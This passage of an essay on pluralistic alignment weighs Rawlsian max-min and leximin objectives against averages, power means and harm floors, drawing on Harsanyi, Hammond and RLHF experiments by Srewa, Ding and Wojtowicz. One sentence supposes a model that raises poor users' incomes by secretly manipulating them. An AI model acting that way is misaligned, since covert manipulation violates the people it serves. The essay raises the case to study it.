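Gabriel is not always clear about this. He says we should ask whether an AI system does the most it can for "the least advantaged member of that system", and whether another design would do more. If we ask this about each system separately, we run into Franke's problem, and the two systems in the example stay at 6 and 6. The worst-off member of a system may also be well off in society, as when a bank's software gives its worst terms to the poorest of its millionaire clients. Gabriel's question works better if we ask how the design, together with everything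 else, affects society's least advantaged.

He does give a good reason not to leave everything to taxes and transfers. Primary goods include the social bases of self-respect, and a cash payment may not restore what a person loses when a welfare system treats her as a suspect. So an institution that can avoid the insult through better design has a reason to do so, even if the government could later replace her lost income.

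Justice also constrains systems outside the basic structure. According to Gabriel, Rawls didn't count the media as part of the basic structure, but still required a society to organise them so that citizens' political liberties keep their fair value. A developer could have a similar duty not to undermine just institutions. That duty would restrict what a model may do without requiring the developer to maximise anyone's reward.

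### What a faithful test would measure

To test a model by Rawls's principles, a developer or regulator would have to start with social positions instead of clusters of raters. The test would include the lowest income class whether or not its members disliked the model's answers, and it would follow Rawls's order of priority.

| What to measure | Whose results to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
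| Basic liberties | All citizens, and racial or other groups whose rights may be unequal | Whether a parole model treats similar prisoners alike |
| Opportunity | Equally able and willing people from different classes | How often a hiring model recommends them for interview |
| Access | Income classes | Who can get help from the model when claiming a benefit |
| Income and wealth | The lowest income class under each available design | Expected income over many years, after taxes and transfers |

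Gabriel thinks the list of basic liberties may have to expand to include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation. Rawls allowed for this, since he thought a full list might depend on a society's technology. If the list did expand this way, a model that raised poor people's incomes by secretly manipulating them would violate a basic liberty, and so would fail before the difference principle was applied.

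The last row can lead to a different conclusion from the rewards. In the taste-group case, the change lowered poor people's average reward from 2.8 to 2.45. But perhaps poor users like the new model less because it is blunter about unclaimed benefits, and they also claim more of them as a result. Their average income might then rise from $15,000 to $15,600. If nothing else changed, the difference principle would favour the new model.

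The difference principle might even favour a model that serves richer people better. Rawls says in §17 that a school system may give more attention to its most gifted students if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured. By the same reasoning, a medical model could be better at helping doctors than at helping poor patients directly, as long as this design, by making doctors better informed, benefited those patients more than any other design would. A test that compared only how well the model answered each group would not measure this indirect benefit.

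Such effects are hard to measure because one person's gain may be another's loss. Suppose 200 people in a town apply for 100 jobs, and a researcher gives half of them a model that improves their applications. If 60 of those with the model and 40 of those without it find work, the model seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. Once all 200 have it, there are still only 100 jobs, and the average chance is 50%, as before. The researcher would have to compare whole towns with and without the model to see what it does for the poor as a class.

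The test would also have to include people who never use the model. Households that can't afford the service provide no choices to learn from and aren't placed in any cluster, so they can't be the group with the lowest reward. Researchers could survey the town to find these households and record whether the model had made it harder for them to get jobs or benefits.

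## What supports or weakens the objective without Rawls

Few developers could run a test that follows a town's poorest households for years. A developer might instead stop claiming to follow Rawls and defend max-min over group rewards on other grounds. One is a 1970s proof that a few conditions on fair rankings imply leximin. Another is evidence that people often favour the worst off when choosing for a group.

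### Conditions that lead to leximin

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule for ranking alternatives that meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever utilities people have, and it compares two alternatives using only the utilities in those two.
- If nobody has less utility in one alternative than in another, and somebody has more, the first is better.
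- It doesn't matter who has which utility. If two people swap utilities, the new alternative ranks equally with the old one.
- Suppose one person is worse off than another in both alternatives, these two disagree about which is better, and everyone else is indifferent. The alternative that the worse-off person prefers is then at least as good.

The last condition, which economists call Hammond equity, builds on one that Sen proposed in 1973. It covers conflicts between only two people, but repeated use makes it very demanding. Suppose three groups have 9, 9 and 2. Hammond equity implies that lowering the first group to 3 and raising the third to 2.2 is at least as good as leaving them unchanged. The same is true of then lowering the second group to 3 and raising the third to 2.4. Two groups have now lost 6 each so that the lowest could gain 0.4. With a thousand groups and smaller steps, the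 condition could justify taking 6 from each of the other 999 for the same gain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the conditions, most plausibly Hammond equity.

The proof also supports leximin rather than the plain minimum. The plain minimum violates the second condition because it ignores gains to everyone above the lowest group. Leximin prefers a model that gives three groups 1, 6 and 8 to one that gives them all 1. But it counts the higher groups' gains only when the lowest scores are exactly equal, so if the scores were 0.999, 6 and 8, leximin would choose the model that gives every group 1. When rewards are estimated from a sample of choices, a difference that small could easily be an error.

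Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that the result depends on which comparisons between people we can make. If we can tell who is better off than whom but can't compare the sizes of gains and losses, the first three conditions lead to leximin when combined with a requirement to ignore people who are indifferent and a weak preference for equality. The first three conditions alone lead to adding up everyone's utilities if we can compare gains and losses but not who is better off.

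Learned rewards are closer to the second case, because raters' choices don't determine the constant in each group's reward. A developer who accepts the first three conditions and wants a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants has to maximise a sum. To use the argument for leximin, she needs a way to tell which group is worse off.

### Spending without limit on the worst off

Harsanyi argued against giving priority to the worst off with examples from medicine and education. In the medical example, from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, two patients are critically ill with pneumonia and a doctor has enough antibiotic for one. The first patient is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the second patient, who is less fortunate, but that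 by common sense the doctor should treat the first, because the drug would do that patient much more good.

As he describes it, the case doesn't count against leximin if we compare outcomes. Treating the first patient might leave the two with 40 years and 0, and treating the second might leave them with 0 and half a year. The minimum is 0 either way, so leximin compares the better-off patient in each outcome and favours treating the first. But the objection returns if the first patient would live for 10 years without the drug. Leximin then favours treating the second patient, who gains six months while the first loses 30 years.

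Harsanyi's next case works without changes. A society can spend its surplus on advanced mathematics for a gifted student or on training that might teach a person with a severe intellectual disability to tie his shoelaces. The second person will be worse off than the first either way, so the rule requires the training, however little it helps. Arrow described medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and are so expensive that they would reduce everyone else to poverty. A rule based only on the lowest position seems to require them.

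Harsanyi attributes to Rawls the reply that denying a person something because others would benefit more treats him merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that we use a person as a means when we use his body, his abilities or perhaps his property, not when we deny him resources to which he had no prior claim. He adds that if the argument worked, it would count even more strongly against sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one. His answer is convincing for rater groups, since none of them owns the model's behaviour.

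A better defense of the objective is that such choices may be rare. Harsanyi concedes that his examples are special and that the two approaches probably agree in most situations, though he rightly insists on comparing them where they differ. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the majority lost very little. Training also limits a group's losses in a way that Arrow's procedures do not, because a group that loses enough becomes the lowest itself. But it might lose a great deal first. If the lowest group's reward is 1 and another group's is 9, max-min allows the second to fall almost to 1 for the smallest gain to the first.

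A developer can often give a hard-to-please group its own model or a setting that changes the style of answers, whereas Harsanyi's doctor had only one dose. The objection is therefore serious only where one model has to serve everyone.

### What people choose for others

Harsanyi relied on common sense, which researchers can test. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (2020), Gates, Griffiths and Dragan asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, and showed them how much utility each guest would get from each of four drinks. In the paper's illustration, one drink gives the guests 3 and 4, the smallest gap between them; another gives 5 and 8, the highest minimum; a third gives 4 and 11, the highest total; and the last gives 2 and 12, the highest single utility.

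Of these four aims, raising the worse-off guest's utility best explained people's choices, although the choices were also consistent, to a lesser extent, with raising the total and reducing the gap. When participants were told they were players themselves, their choices shifted towards raising the total.

In later experiments with multi-step tasks, participants still favoured whoever was worst off across the whole task rather than at each step. They would presumably accept one bad drink for a guest, for example, if she did well over the evening. The finding gives some support to the way MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts before finding the lowest.

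These results support giving the worst off some priority, but not absolute priority. Gates and colleagues note that the best choice for the worst-off guest in their experiments was similar to the choice with the highest total, so participants did not face anything like Arrow's expensive treatment. Participants also saw both guests' utilities as numbers on one scale, but a developer can't assume that two learned rewards share a scale. *Intuitions of Compromise*, the study of group disagreements described earlier, dropped the minimum from its main experiments as counter-intuitive.

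### Between the average and the minimum

A developer who wants to give the worst off priority, but not without limit, can use the adjustable averages described earlier. For n groups with equal weights, the formula is

M(r₁, …, rₙ) = ((r₁ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where p is at most 1. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which ranks alternatives exactly as the Nash product does. Economists call the family power means. The table applies five of them to the three models compared earlier.

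| Exponent p | Rewards of 2 and 2 | Rewards of 5 and 3 | Rewards of 9 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| −1 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| −2 | 2 | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The third model ranks first until p falls to somewhere between −1 and −2, where the second overtakes it. So a developer can give the lower group a good deal of priority and still reject max-min's choice. If two groups have rewards of 1 and 4, then at p = −1 a gain of 0.1 for the lower group can outweigh a loss of up to about 1.07 for the higher one. The average would allow a loss of only 0.1, and the minimum any loss short of 3.

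*Projection Optimization* reports that conditions such as monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance lead to this family of power means. These conditions don't determine p, so they support the average and the minimum equally well. Power means also need positive rewards with a meaningful zero. To provide this, the paper assumes that a known base model has the same expected reward on every objective, which is one of the assumptions about the zero examined earlier.

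An example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* shows why someone might want to use a rule other than the average. Half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. All three answers average ½, but the egalitarian rule and the Nash product both select B, the compromise. Every power mean with p below 1 also selects B, so the example doesn't favor the minimum over those other rules.

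Max-min over expected rewards might not select B. A model that gives A half the time and C half the time also has an expected reward of ½ for each group, so it ties with a model that always gives B. If the developer wants each answer to be a compromise, she has to apply the rule to individual answers before averaging over them.

Some developers use the minimum for an unrelated purpose, as a guard against errors when several reward models estimate the same preference.

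### Minimum, average and adaptive weights in training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several rules for aggregating preferences in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys and treated each country as a group. In their "federated" setup, each group keeps its own data and sends only rewards to the developer.

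In one task, the model ranked the possible answers to a question from most to least popular. A country's reward depended on how many answers the model put in the right place, with more credit for the top places. If there were four answers and the model got only the first one right, the reward was 0.4.

The researchers trained on the lowest country's reward, the average, the highest, or an adaptive mixture. The adaptive rule keeps a running record of each group's rewards and gives more weight to groups that have done badly. If two groups have records of 0.6 and 0.7, their weights are about 73% and 27%. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule switches to a plain average.

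Training on the minimum gave an average score of 0.53 and a lowest-country score of 0.44. Training on the average did better on both, with 0.58 and 0.47. The adaptive rule had the highest average, 0.61, but its lowest-country score was 0.45.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, repeated the comparison with a revised adaptive rule, three models and a second dataset, OpinionQA, whose groups are US demographics. The table gives the ranking results, with the average over groups first and the lowest group's score second.

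| Groups and model | Trained on minimum | Trained on average | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.499, 0.285 |
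| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.450, 0.230 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest group a higher score than averaging did in all six rows, though by only 0.003 in one. It lowered the average score in three rows and raised it slightly in the other three. Adaptive weighting gave the lowest group its best score in four rows.

In a second task, the models predicted what share of each group chose each answer. On the country data, the minimum and the average gave the lowest country almost the same score with Gemma (0.808 and 0.812) and Llama (0.801 and 0.802). With Qwen, the smallest model, the minimum did much better than the average (0.786 and 0.706). The adaptive rule did best with all three models.

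Another rule can raise the lowest score more than training on the minimum does only if that training fails to find the model with the highest possible lowest score. Part of the explanation may be that the 2025 formula takes the lowest reward on each question separately, like the stricter objective described earlier, while the reported score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Training on one group at a time also discards useful information from the other groups' rewards. So the experiments are better evidence about how to train than about what to aim for. A developer who wants the highest possible lowest score could use adaptive weights to get it.

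The scores in these experiments have a common scale, because 1 means perfect agreement for every group and no hidden constant can change which group is lowest. But they measure agreement with a group's answers, not how well off the group is. Srewa and colleagues plotted eight US groups, including people who earn over $100,000 and people who didn't finish high school. For Gemma with adaptive weights, the lowest-scoring group was men, at 0.88, although men were not the least advantaged of those groups by any ordinary standard. A group scores low when one set of predictions can't match its opinions as well as everyone else's, so a rich group with unusual opinions can score low too.

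The survey answers were also partly estimates. Because many countries lacked answers to some questions, a separate model predicted each group's answers, and the researchers used these predictions both to train their models and to test them. If the separate model misjudged a group, the test scores would not show the mistake.

A developer can also favour the worst off earlier, when deciding whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who can collect real labels for only a fifth of the comparisons and relies on an AI model to guess the rest, which it does poorly for some people. The paper scores the accuracy of each person's labels on a 100-point scale and combines these scores in a welfare function whose exponent works like p. It proves that if one choice of labels gives the worst-served person a higher score than any other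 choice, the welfare function ranks that choice first when the exponent is low enough.

In Ding and colleagues' tests on simulated people, lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 raised the score of the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Choosing labels by how much they were likely to correct, instead of at random, raised that score by 4.8 to 5.7 points, even with the exponent at 1. After training on the labels, changing the welfare settings moved each measure by at most 0.13 points. The tests concerned people whom a model misunderstood, and better information could help those people without requiring the developer to take a stand on inequality. Better information can't settle a conflict between groups whose preferences the developer already knows.

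### An average with a floor

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose another way to protect people who do badly, which they call harm-bounded alignment. The developer sets a floor for each person or group and chooses the model with the highest weighted average among those that keep everyone at or above the floor:

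maximise Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every n

Here Uₙ is the welfare of person n, wₙ is that person's weight in the average, and bₙ is the floor. In the film case, if each group counts in proportion to its size, the results depend on the floor as follows.

| Floor | Warm comment given | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.2 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
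| 1.1 | 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. With a floor of 0.6, the minority's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which matches the majority's. A group safely above its floor gets no extra weight, no matter how much worse off it is than other groups.

The last row is the max-min choice. If the developer sets the floor at the highest level any model can reach for everyone, only max-min models remain, and the method selects the one with the highest average. As long as everyone has some weight in that average, no other model would be better for some and worse for nobody. Maximizing the minimum alone doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't count gains to anyone above the bottom.

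Unlike max-min, a lower floor doesn't require the developer to know which group is worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to what that person would get from a model that chose at random between two answers. Adding a constant to a group's reward raises its reward under both models equally, so it changes neither the group's welfare nor whether that welfare is above a floor of zero. Using the same baseline for everyone still assumes that random answers are equally bad for everyone. Another option is to limit each person's loss to a small share, such as 5%, of the most that person could gain from any model.

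The researchers fitted preferences to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers, then calculated how each person would fare under different objectives. Both ordinary RLHF and maximizing the average left some people worse off than random answers would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum reward prevented this, but the average fell as the minimum rose. Most of that fall came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off.

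Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to floors too, at least high ones. In the film case, a floor at the level of random answers already requires the even mixture. The same paper offers a softer constraint based on "public spirit", under which people accept a loss if it brings a large enough gain in average welfare. Suppose they accept any loss no greater than that gain. A move from rewards of 5 and 3 to 9 and 2.5 would then be acceptable, because the second group loses 0.5 and the average rises by 1.75. Moving away from the even mixture in the film case would be unacceptable, because each loss of 0.1 to the minority raises the average by only 0.06.

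Harm-bounded alignment closely resembles restricted utility, the rival that Rawls found hardest to answer. Both maximise an average subject to a guaranteed minimum. Restricted utility also protects basic liberties and fair opportunity, and its minimum is meant to be enough for a decent life, whereas harm-bounded alignment's minimum, doing better than random answers, guarantees very little. Rawls's main reply to restricted utility appeals to reciprocity, an argument that is hard for a developer to use.

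Rawls's complaint that people would keep arguing about the level of the minimum is easier to apply to AI training. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors give power to whoever sets them, and they don't say who that should be. With max-min, the developer doesn't have to choose a floor, because the objective always uses the highest one that any model can reach, however much reward the other groups lose.
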